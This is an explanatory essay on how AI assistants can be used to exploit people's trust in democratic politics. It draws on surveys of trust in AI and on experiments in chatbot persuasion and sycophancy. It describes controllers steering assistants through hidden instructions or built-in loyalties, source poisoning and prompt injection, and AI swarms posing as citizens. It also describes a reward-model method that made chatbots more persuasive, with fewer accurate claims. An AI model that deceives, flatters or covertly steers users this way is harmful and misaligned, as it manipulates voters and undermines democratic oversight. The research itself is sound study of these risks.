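# The weaponisation of trust by AI systems and its effect on democratic government

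## What does it mean to weaponise trust, and why does democratic government depend on trust?

To weaponise trust is to use the trust that people place in an AI system, or in a person or source that the system imitates, to move them towards ends that they do not know about and would object to. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots and agents that people use for information, advice and everyday tasks. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Users also ask these systems political questions, and often have no practical way to check the answers.

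Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her ballot before the 2026 primary and asked Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, whom to vote for. Claude at first declined, according to *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. She then asked for well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options. Claude linked to voter guides, described each race and advised her to back the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over a city councillor, Nithya Raman, as the way to stop a Republican. Nobody appears to have interfered with that answer. But someone could make an assistant steer the same request towards a candidate of their choosing, and a voter in Taylor's position would probably not notice.

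### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness to rely on someone or something without checking, when you would be harmed if they let you down. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in a 2002 Reith Lecture that people who have guarantees or proofs do not need to trust, and that trust matters because guarantees cannot cover everything.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See distinguish them in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of how people work with autopilots and other machines, because either can occur without the other. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. A voter may also rely on an assistant while doubting it. Chris Johnson of Atlanta asked ChatGPT to name the most libertarian candidate in his primary, but told the New York Times that he was not sure everything in the answer was correct. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional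 Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers often measure appropriate trust and appropriate reliance in the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the AI's predictions. A study of "trust" may therefore have measured compliance, which can also result from hurry or indifference.

Trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing being trusted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* gives two clear conditions for it, competence at the task and willingness to do it. We learn little about who deserves trust from knowing who receives it. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill observes that pollsters can easily ask whom people trust, but evidence of trustworthiness is hard to get because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. In her examples, professionals mistakenly trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, and parents mistakenly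 refused a measles vaccine that was safer than the disease.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the trusted thing is. Lee and See picture calibrated trust as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted a faulty navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust led paper-mill operators to reject automated controllers that could have helped them. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) adds that too little trust can cause harm in medicine.

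Two refinements to the idea of calibrated trust matter for politics. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* reports a stricter definition, on which trust is calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. Suppose a voter trusts an accurate assistant because it sounds sure of itself. Her trust happens to match its quality, but if someone changed the assistant's accuracy and kept its tone, she would trust it just as much. The second refinement is to consider whether the assistant is willing to serve the user, as well as whether it is able to. Lee and See's graph plots trust against capability, but an assistant can answer nearly every factual question correctly and still favour someone on the few questions that person cares about, which a good score on an accuracy test would not reveal.

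### Friends and services

The philosopher Annette Baier, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, held that betrayal distinguishes trust from mere reliance. A broken alarm clock, for example, disappoints its owner but does not betray him. An AI assistant has a controller, meaning the company, government or person able to change how it behaves. The controller can betray people through the assistant, even if the assistant itself is like the alarm clock.

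In his 2023 talk *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust. Interpersonal trust is what one has in a friend. It rests on morals and reputation, and it concerns the friend's intentions more than any particular act. Social trust is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably, and it rests mainly on laws and security technologies. One can ask a friend to carry a parcel across town or pay the post office to do it. Both work, but only social trust can support a worldwide delivery system.

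Schneier argues that people confuse the two kinds of trust and treat companies as friends when they are services. He expects AI to make this confusion much worse. An assistant converses in natural language, so users think of it as human-like, and it learns intimate things about them in order to be useful. Users cannot see its training or its secret instructions. Schneier calls such services double agents because they work for the user and secretly for the owner. He asks how anyone would know whether a chatbot's account of a political issue favoured the party that had paid the most.

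He was making a forecast, and the voters in the New York Times story only partly bear it out. Robert Siebelink, a Californian who chose a candidate for governor with Claude's help, said it felt like chatting over coffee with a political expert. Rikki Powers of Baltimore sensibly treated Claude as a service. He checked some of the links it gave him and said he would never tell an AI how he had voted. Exploitation also doesn't require the confusion Schneier describes, because someone who feels no warmth toward an assistant and uses it only as a reference book may still copy its answer onto the ballot.

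### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any attempt, fair or unfair, to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion, at the fair end, as open about its goals and dependent on evidence that survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation deceives people or bypasses their judgement, so it would be less effective if they understood it. The same paper treats deception, which is deliberately causing false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation.

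The word "deliberately" is awkward to apply to software, so *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition of deception from Ward and colleagues that is based only on behaviour. An agent is deceiving rather than persuading if it does not operate as though the claim it promotes is true. A tester can investigate this by changing the system's inputs and watching what it does. For example, an assistant that tells voters a polling place has closed, yet directs a delivery driver to its open door, is not operating as though its own claim were true. Deception under this definition does not require lying, so accurate statements chosen to mislead can also qualify.

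Manipulation is harder to define. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts from the idea that manipulation gets a person to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Honest argument does that too, so the definition needs a further condition. A common one is that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason, but some ordinary cases are hard to fit to it. A guilt trip, for example, may remind someone of a real obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists guilt trips alongside nagging, peer pressure and making someone doubt their own judgement, and notes that perhaps not everyone would count each of them as manipulation. Bengio and colleagues report that AI researchers also disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. This matters in practice because a rule broad enough to stop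 every manipulative output would probably also stop some useful teaching.

The definition of weaponised trust avoids part of this disagreement because it depends on whether the person knows the purpose and would object to it, whatever tactic is used. It therefore covers stealth persuasion, in which an assistant slips arguments into conversations about other things without telling the user, even if every argument is sound. But applying the test requires a guess about whether someone would object if they knew, and a loyal party supporter might not mind a hidden push towards the party.

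### Three routes to the same ballot

**The controller steers the assistant.** Suppose Taylor sends her photograph to an assistant whose owner wants one candidate for mayor to win. The owner could tell the assistant to favour that candidate in the system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally do not see. Or the owner could train it to do so during post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, which shapes how it behaves in conversation. The answer Taylor gets would still link to voter guides and describe each race, but it would describe that candidate a little more warmly. This uses her trust in the assistant to benefit the owner, or whoever has paid or pressured the owner.

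Whether the assistant is the deceiver here depends on what its owner did. By the behavioural definition, a model deceives if it has the accurate record and follows an order to misstate it. If the owner instead trained the model on a slanted record, and it operates as though that record were true, the model is a tool and the owner is the only deceiver. A hidden loyalty, which is a disposition built into a model to serve someone's interests without its users knowing, can make the model a deceiver without any new instruction. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have trained simple hidden objectives into AI systems, but that nobody has established how feasible such tampering would be in practice, and some researchers expect security measures to prevent it. Schneier holds that a human remains responsible in every such case, and calling the model a deceiver does not reduce that responsibility.

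**Outsiders corrupt what the assistant says.** Suppose the owner is honest, but a rival campaign has filled obscure websites with invented endorsements for the assistant to find. The assistant reads them and passes them on to the voter. This again depends on the voter's trust in the assistant, but the outsider gains and the owner is also a victim. The assistant is normally only a tool here, since it treats the planted claims as true. Bengio and colleagues list related attacks, including prompt injection (malicious inputs that manipulate a system) and corrupting the databases that a system relies on.

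Mild uses of this route are already ordinary campaigning. The New York Times story describes strategists who publish more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points. This is hard to call an abuse if the material is true and carries the campaign's name, although a voter may not realise that layout affected what she read.

**An AI system poses as a trusted person or crowd.** In this version, the voter sends her photograph to a chat window on a site that imitates the county election office, where an AI posing as a helpful clerk tells her that one contest no longer counts. Or she asks a neighbourhood group for a second opinion, and the dozen residents who agree with each other are an AI swarm, meaning many AI-run accounts that coordinate while appearing to be separate people. The deception can work even if she has no trust in AI, because it relies on her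 trust in a public office or in her neighbours.

In January 2024, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to save their vote for November. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues report in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that the calls reached an estimated 25,000 voters and displayed a local political official's number. The voice generator was a tool used by whoever ordered the calls. But an AI-run swarm account that answers questions about its invented childhood is much closer to being a deceiver, because it has to keep up the pretence in each reply.

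Weaponising trust is different from making an honest error. An assistant may name the wrong candidate because its information is old or because it has misread the photograph. The voter may suffer the same harm, but nobody has deliberately influenced her. Schneier separates "hidden exploitation" from failures such as mistaken expertise, where users take a confident tone for knowledge, and incompetence, where they believe a system can do something it cannot.

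The cases look alike to her. Even a consistent tilt towards one candidate proves little, because it may be unintended. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Showing that someone weaponised an answer requires evidence of what people did, such as the instructions they wrote, the pages they planted or the accounts they ran. Some cases are harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues describe products that developers have optimised for engagement and that then reinforce harmful beliefs, perhaps without anyone intending it. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, can have that effect.

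### What democratic government needs trust for

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe government as a loop, though they say this is a simplification. Citizens send signals to institutions through votes, public comments, letters, petitions and lawsuits. Institutions turn these signals into decisions, then explain the decisions clearly enough for people to understand them, contest them and use them when they next send a signal. The loop shows where government depends on trust.

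Voters cannot investigate every candidate (Siebelink faced 61 for governor alone), so they act on what others tell them. Officials who read comments and letters assume that these come from real people and mean what they appear to mean. Citizens who read a ruling or a published count cannot redo the work behind it. A government that had to prove everything to everyone would decide very little. The historian Pierre Rosanvallon, in *Counter-Democracy*, calls trust an institutional economiser because it removes the need for many procedures of verification and proof.

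Abuse can enter at each of these points. The ballot example belongs to the signalling stage, and it is troubling because every later step can work perfectly. Officials count Taylor's vote correctly, even though it is partly somebody else's choice. If officials rely on an assistant that someone has steered, the decision itself goes wrong. A false or unbelievable explanation weakens accountability, which is the duty of those with public power to explain their decisions to people who can question and sanction them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list seven ways AI can make institutions fail, several of which involve no deceit. For instance, when everyone uses AI to write to an agency, a fluent letter is no longer a sign of effort or strong feeling, so officials can misread the public even though every letter is genuine.

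### Why more trust is not always better

Democracies also depend on distrust, and have from the start. Rosanvallon finds it in a manifesto published in London in 1649, the "Agreement of the Free People of England", which demanded wide suffrage and limited terms of office, citing the "woeful experience" of corruption. He argues that winning an election makes a government legitimate but does not make it trusted, and that democracies have responded by "organizing distrust" through oversight, means of blocking power and the testing of judgements. Audits, a free press and a parliamentary opposition all serve this purpose. Warren (1999), introducing the collection *Democracy and Trust*, calls the relationship between democracy and trust paradoxical because democratic systems give citizens many chances to oversee the powerful, yet citizens must trust one another enough to act together. In his own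 chapter, *Democratic theory and trust*, he adds that democratic progress has most often begun with distrust of authorities.

So a fall in trust may be a good thing. Stoker, Jennings and Norris, in *Is a Crisis of Trust Necessarily a Bad Thing?*, compared public confidence in national institutions with World Bank estimates of the quality of government in 58 societies. Both were high in Norway and Sweden and low in Iraq, Mexico and Peru, so by this measure people in all five countries had judged about right. In China, Russia and Belarus, confidence was much higher than the estimates justified. These results depend heavily on how quality is measured (the researchers expect many countries' positions to change if economic growth were used instead), and people living under authoritarian governments may not tell a pollster what they think. Still, the comparison separates two mistakes that a single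 trust score hides: trusting institutions that don't deserve it and distrusting those that do. Norris (2022), in *In Praise of Skepticism*, concludes from surveys in more than 100 societies that researchers and commentators commonly underestimate the danger of credulous trust in authorities.

Organised distrust has to produce evidence that ordinary people can use. O'Neill points out that public trust fell during two or three decades of ever stricter accountability, and she suspects this is partly because audits and reports often mean nothing to non-experts. AI assistants raise a more basic difficulty, which is that outsiders may never see the evidence. Opponents and reporters can read a campaign leaflet and attack it. But when a voter asks an assistant about a photo of her ballot, the answer appears only on her screen, and no journalist, auditor or rival candidate will see it unless she shows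 it to someone.

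## How much do people trust AI systems, and is that trust deserved?

An AI system's private answer to a voter can steer her only if she is willing to act on it. Surveys give very different impressions of how many people are. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reported that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. It was published by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group that surveys people around the world about AI every other month. But *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) ranked AI as the tenth most distrusted of the 198 kinds of business that the polling company Morning Consult tracks in the United States, one place worse than social media.

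### What the 58% figure measures

Researchers seem to have asked people about chatbots and politicians separately, although the index's wording suggests that they asked people to compare the two. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of participants in the project's fourth round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes the chatbot question in the same terms. So 58% appears to be the share who trust chatbots, which somebody later turned into a comparison. CleanTechnica (2026) was still repeating the comparison in August.

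If 58% of people trust a chatbot and 28% trust officials, the share who trust the chatbot but not the officials could be as low as 30%, if everyone who trusts officials also trusts the chatbot, or as high as 58%, if nobody trusts both. The Collective Intelligence Project asked one question that compared the two directly, and only 37% thought that an AI could decide better for them than the people who represent them in government (*How the World Lives with AI*). The share who trust a chatbot is also lower in two other sources, at 55% in the index and 50% in the project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, which pools three survey rounds.

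Thinking that AI could decide better is also different from wanting it to decide. In its ninth round, with 1,103 participants, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 3.7% wanted an AI to settle community decisions for them, while 49.7% wanted one that would help them understand the issues as they decided. A steered assistant could abuse that kind of help. Some of AI's appeal probably comes from disappointment with politicians, and that appeal predates ChatGPT. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) describes a poll of 2,500 adults in seven European countries, a quarter of whom would have preferred AI to make policy decisions.

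The project found that 55% of respondents trust chatbots to act in people's best interests, while about 34% trust the companies that make them to do what is right. The two questions differ slightly, but a gap this large suggests that many people rely on an assistant without thinking much about the company that can change how it behaves.

### Why the surveys conflict

Morning Consult asks whether people trust each brand "to do the right thing", which is much closer to the project's question about companies than to its question about chatbots. On company trust, the two sets of results do not conflict much. The ranking also compares AI with thousands of consumer brands that few people have any reason to distrust, so AI can be among the most distrusted industries even though more people trust its brands than distrust them. For the average leading AI brand, about 25% of Americans expressed trust,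 17% distrust and 58% had no opinion.

The samples differ too. The index calls the project's participants "a representative sample of the globe", but the project's note on the ninth round says it is not a nationally representative poll. It recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, and 67% were under 35. Morning Consult surveys American adults, only 49% of whom reported using chatbots in April 2026. When it asked 1,048 adults about AI itself rather than brands, 36% said they did not trust it at all, up from 27% the previous August. The figure was 48% among rural Americans and people over 65.

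Youth alone doesn't explain the difference, because Generation Z was the least trusting age group in the American data. Country probably matters more. According to Laughlin, ChatGPT's net trust (the percentage who trust it minus the percentage who distrust it) is 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. A worldwide sample will look much more trusting than an American one.

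The surveys agree that people trust government less than AI companies. Americans gave AI companies a net score of −14 for using AI responsibly, compared with −22 for news organisations and −28 for the federal government. A chatbot can have little public trust and still be trusted more than the people and institutions that might correct it.

### Assistants that were always wrong

None of these surveys can show whether the trust is deserved. To find that out, researchers need to know how reliable an assistant is and check whether people rely on it accordingly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by controlling the assistant's accuracy.

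In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated how confident they were. They got 49% right, about what they would have got by guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. After each conversation the student gave a final answer and then saw the correct one. The fifth conversation, which served as the test, was about a question the student had felt unsure about, and the chatbot always disagreed with the student's original answer.

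The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. The third randomly assigned students to see them or not, and made persuasion harder by having the chatbot now argue against the student's most confident *correct* answer. The table shows how often students adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Final question | Saw correct answers earlier? | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
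|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student sure and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student sure and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who received feedback adjusted their trust in the assistant, but only partly. Most unsure students still followed it after seeing it fail four times. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the difference between 38% and 48% is within the range of chance).

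A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using adults recruited online who all received feedback. On the first disagreement, before either adviser had a track record, people switched to GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50% of the time. Trust started high and fell with evidence of mistakes, whereas the researchers had expected it to start low and build up.

GPT-5 partly deserved that head start. When the researchers assigned the correct answer, it made false statements in about 5% of conversations. The human advisers did so in 35%, sometimes inventing facts to support a true conclusion. So it may be reasonable to trust a chatbot over a random stranger on a physics question. But people in these experiments wrongly kept trusting GPT-5 when somebody had told it to mislead them.

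People were also bad at recognising that this had happened. Students in the first experiment could tell that the always-wrong assistant was often wrong, but they thought it was almost equally likely to have made errors as to have been instructed to argue for wrong answers. This matters for weaponised trust because someone who attributes a false answer to a mistake has no particular reason to stop using the assistant.

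These effects are unusually large. Jones and colleagues note that opinions typically shift by 5 to 15 percentage points in comparable studies, while confidence shifted by as much as 48 in theirs. Students had no financial stake in accuracy and probably little emotional attachment to their answers. The researchers measured beliefs immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

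### Why politics offers so little feedback

People mostly ask assistants about things they do not already know, so they are badly placed to catch mistakes. In many areas they find out eventually, when a recipe fails or a program will not run. Political advice rarely gets a test like that. If an assistant gives a voter the wrong closing time for a polling station, she finds out only when she arrives too late to vote. If it tells her that a candidate's housing plan will lower rents, she may wait years for a result, and rents will also depend on interest rates and wages. If that candidate loses, nobody ever tries the plan. Jones and colleagues list political questions among those that may never get a decisive answer.

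In the experiments, students received feedback on a screen and had no reason to doubt it. Voters, however, may distrust the organisation that wrote a fact-check. The researchers do not know whether feedback from a disputed source would have the same effect.

The truth was easier to argue for than a falsehood only when the listener was already confident. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a chatbot arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over one arguing for a falsehood when the listener was 90% confident, but only about one point when the listener was 50% confident. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A voter looking up an obscure judicial contest is likely to have little confidence, so the truth would have little advantage. A committed partisan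 asking about abortion or immigration is probably more confident, but the researchers are unsure how far their findings extend to subjects tied to people's identities.

Without feedback, students often resisted the assistant's false claims on questions they felt sure about, but still trusted it on the next question as much as anyone else did.

### Where over-trust comes from

A chatbot explains itself fluently and at length. In the third experiment, students who received only a one-line message giving the "correct answer", with no argument, adopted it 17% of the time, compared with 42% for students who had a conversation. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as those of the human advisers and used much more mathematics and analogy. When a person gives a detailed explanation, it is some evidence that they have studied the subject, but a language model can produce one just as easily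 for a wrong answer.

People can respond socially to an AI's human-like manner even when they know it is a machine. Among those who talked to GPT-5, 94% correctly identified it as an AI. In the Global Dialogues surveys, 36.3% of participants said they had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious.

Users can check an assistant's work on subjects they know, and they may then trust it on subjects they don't. Part of the first experiment comes close to testing this. After the chatbot correctly answered four questions that students felt sure about, it made a false claim about a question they felt unsure about, and 96% of them accepted it. This is suggestive at best, because only 24 students were in that position and the earlier questions were not really easy. But trusting an assistant on this basis is risky, because its accuracy can vary unpredictably from one question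 to the next.

Familiarity with a chatbot may increase people's trust in it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered the previous sessions, another's had a profile drawn from a questionnaire, and the third group's started afresh each day. In all three groups, people felt slightly closer to the chatbot and thought it slightly more competent as the days went by. Personalisation did not make these increases larger. Everyone used a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether the increases came from the chatbots or from getting used to the experiment.

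At the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. The rate at which people revealed personal information grew faster when the chatbot remembered them. These people also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions in a separate task, but no more of its impossible ones. These results about memory were exploratory and may not hold up. If they do, memory would matter more because it helps whoever controls the assistant learn about people than because it makes people trust it.

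**Automation bias** is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and it can persist even when they have doubts. Students who had seen the always-wrong assistant fail rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still followed it. Jones and colleagues found that people who described themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, while people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder.

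### Sycophancy, and the gap between liking advice and following it

Sycophancy is common and has attracted more worry than any other cause, but the evidence on it is more reassuring than most experts expected. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that 87% of AI advisers affirmed what the user was inclined to do, against 47% of human advisers with nearly the same instructions. Users noticed the agreement and did not mind, and those who found their adviser more sycophantic also tended to find it less manipulative. Jones and colleagues found that when a chatbot's first message flattered someone, the odds that the person would end up agreeing with it were about 2.5 times as high, but they did not assign flattery at random, so they cannot say that it caused the agreement.

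Maier and colleagues then tested whether any of this changed what people did with money. They entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before answering, some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated the AI as far more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

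The reason may be that the AI did not push for anything. When asked directly how to split the money, the same model gave all £97 to the charity in all 20 tries. In conversation it recommended £36.70 on average, almost exactly what the human advisers suggested, because it adapted to the person it was talking to. The experiment is good evidence that people can admire an adviser without following its advice, but much weaker evidence about an assistant instructed to persuade them. Jones and colleagues cite several experiments in which such assistants did change political opinions.

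Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether flattering assistants make people's decisions more extreme. Their 1,500 participants each made 10 decisions from a set of 30 that included investing, sharing money with a stranger and judging an economic policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to have no conversation, a conversation with an ordinary chatbot, or a conversation with a chatbot told to be more supportive. If sycophancy makes people more extreme, those leaning in opposite directions should end up further apart.

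The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But the two sides ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted the opposite. People also became slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. The more supportive chatbot narrowed the gap less but did not widen it, and people found it less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one.

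Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments the assistant includes. This fits their finding that regular AI users moved closer together than people who rarely use it. It also helps to interpret the alarming-sounding Global Dialogues result that 44.5% of people feel more certain of their beliefs after talking to AI and only 4.8% feel less certain. Participants in the 30-task experiment also became more confident, even though the conversations had, on average, moved them away from their initial positions.

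I would not extend this comfort to hidden steering, though.

Users can discount flattery because they have met it before, but a voter who does not know that her assistant favours one candidate cannot allow for that bias. The same willingness to learn from an assistant's facts and counterarguments would then help whoever controls the assistant.

### From advice to accounts and companionship

A user can reconsider an assistant's advice before acting on it, but an agent with access to her accounts can act before she does so. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative, through the accounts the user connects. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United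 States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

Setting up an account does not show how much a person lets the agent do. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, using an August 2025 survey round, found that around eight in ten people wanted agents to ask permission before high-stakes actions, even if this made them slower. Hardly anyone had let an AI handle their money. The survey predates Dots and Muse, and people may become less careful once approving each step becomes tedious.

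Young people are also using AI for company. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI or using AI had made them lonelier. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) covers a separate survey by the Christian organisation Young Life, which found that most young people with an AI companion find it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

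In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 27% of American adults said they use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of those, 31% considered their chatbot a friend and 39% had told an AI things they would not tell other people.

An experiment on ordinary use, rather than companionship, gives better evidence of cause and effect. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users, most of whom used AI mainly for productivity, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who gave them up for two weeks became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person, and some described asking others for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. Asking others is also relevant to how well people calibrate their trust in AI, because a friend or colleague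 who knows the subject is one of the few sources of feedback most users have.

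## How far can an AI system change political views once a conversation begins?

A voter may trust an assistant and still keep her opinions after talking to it. Researchers have measured how far opinions move by paying tens of thousands of people to discuss politics with chatbots, using much the same method each time. Participants first rate their agreement with a political statement, usually from 0 to 100. They then talk for several minutes to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rate the statement again. A control group answers the same questions but has no persuasive conversation.

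Suppose people start with an average agreement of 50 with a plan to charge drivers for entering a city centre. After the conversation, the persuaded group averages 59 and the control group 51, because answers drift a little anyway. The effect is the difference between the groups, 8 points. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a lot, so this doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides. Researchers also express effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation here were 25 points, the effect would be 8 ÷ 25, or 0.32 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no outcome such as signing a petition, researchers compare shares of people. A rise from 30% to 42% is an increase of 12 percentage points, or 40% in relative terms.

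### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* that December, reports the largest set of these experiments. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and receive the same fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. In the average condition, the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained a month after participants talked to GPT-4o.

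Conversation itself seems to make AI systems more persuasive. In the UK experiments, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when it talked with people than when they read a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but the UK experiments were much larger and could better detect a difference of 3 or 4 points.

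Hackenburg and colleagues then varied how they built and instructed the chatbots. The table shows how much each change added to persuasion and how the share of accurate claims changed.

| What changed | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 points | Rose with size when post-training was the same |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
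| A reward model choosing the replies (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3 points, possibly chance | +4.9 points |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −16 points for the newer GPT-4o |
| Personal information about the user | +0.4 points | – |

Post-training affected persuasiveness more than size did. The two versions of GPT-4o were about equally large and differed only in their post-training, yet the gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.2 points that the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI has not published what it changed, so nobody outside the company can say which change made the newer version more persuasive.

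Someone could use a reward model to deliberately make a chatbot more persuasive. The researchers trained theirs, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from any point in a conversation, how far the participant's opinion would move. Each time a new participant typed something, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one, in what looked like an ordinary chat.

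When a reward model chose among its draft replies, the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. They are probably right, but their reward model was a customised GPT-4o, which they trained through OpenAI's service. The same method added only about 0.6 points to large commercial models, perhaps because those models' draft replies were so similar that choosing among them made little difference.

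Personalisation made surprisingly little difference. The researchers gave some chatbots the participant's age, gender, party, ideology and own explanation of their view, and the gain never exceeded one point. This should ease some fears about AI that targets each voter's psychological weak spots. But even the "unpersonalised" chatbots adapted to what each participant typed, so the experiments measured only the added effect of giving a chatbot this information.

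### More claims, less accuracy

Each chatbot received one of eight sets of instructions. Chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Two methods that human campaigners use did worse than the simple instruction to persuade: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views at length before arguing.

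To see why facts worked, the researchers used GPT-4o to identify 466,769 checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Instructions that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of opinion change. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion between conditions. The researchers assigned instructions at random, but instructions also change other things about a conversation, so a high count may partly reflect some other quality, such as thoroughness.

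Another version of GPT-4o, with access to web search, then scored each claim's accuracy. Its scores agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Overall, it rated 81% of claims accurate. The most persuasive combinations were much less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It made more than 25 such claims per conversation, so a participant would have seen roughly nine or ten inaccurate ones.

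The inaccuracies do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A chatbot that has to keep producing facts may run out of good ones and start making inaccurate claims.

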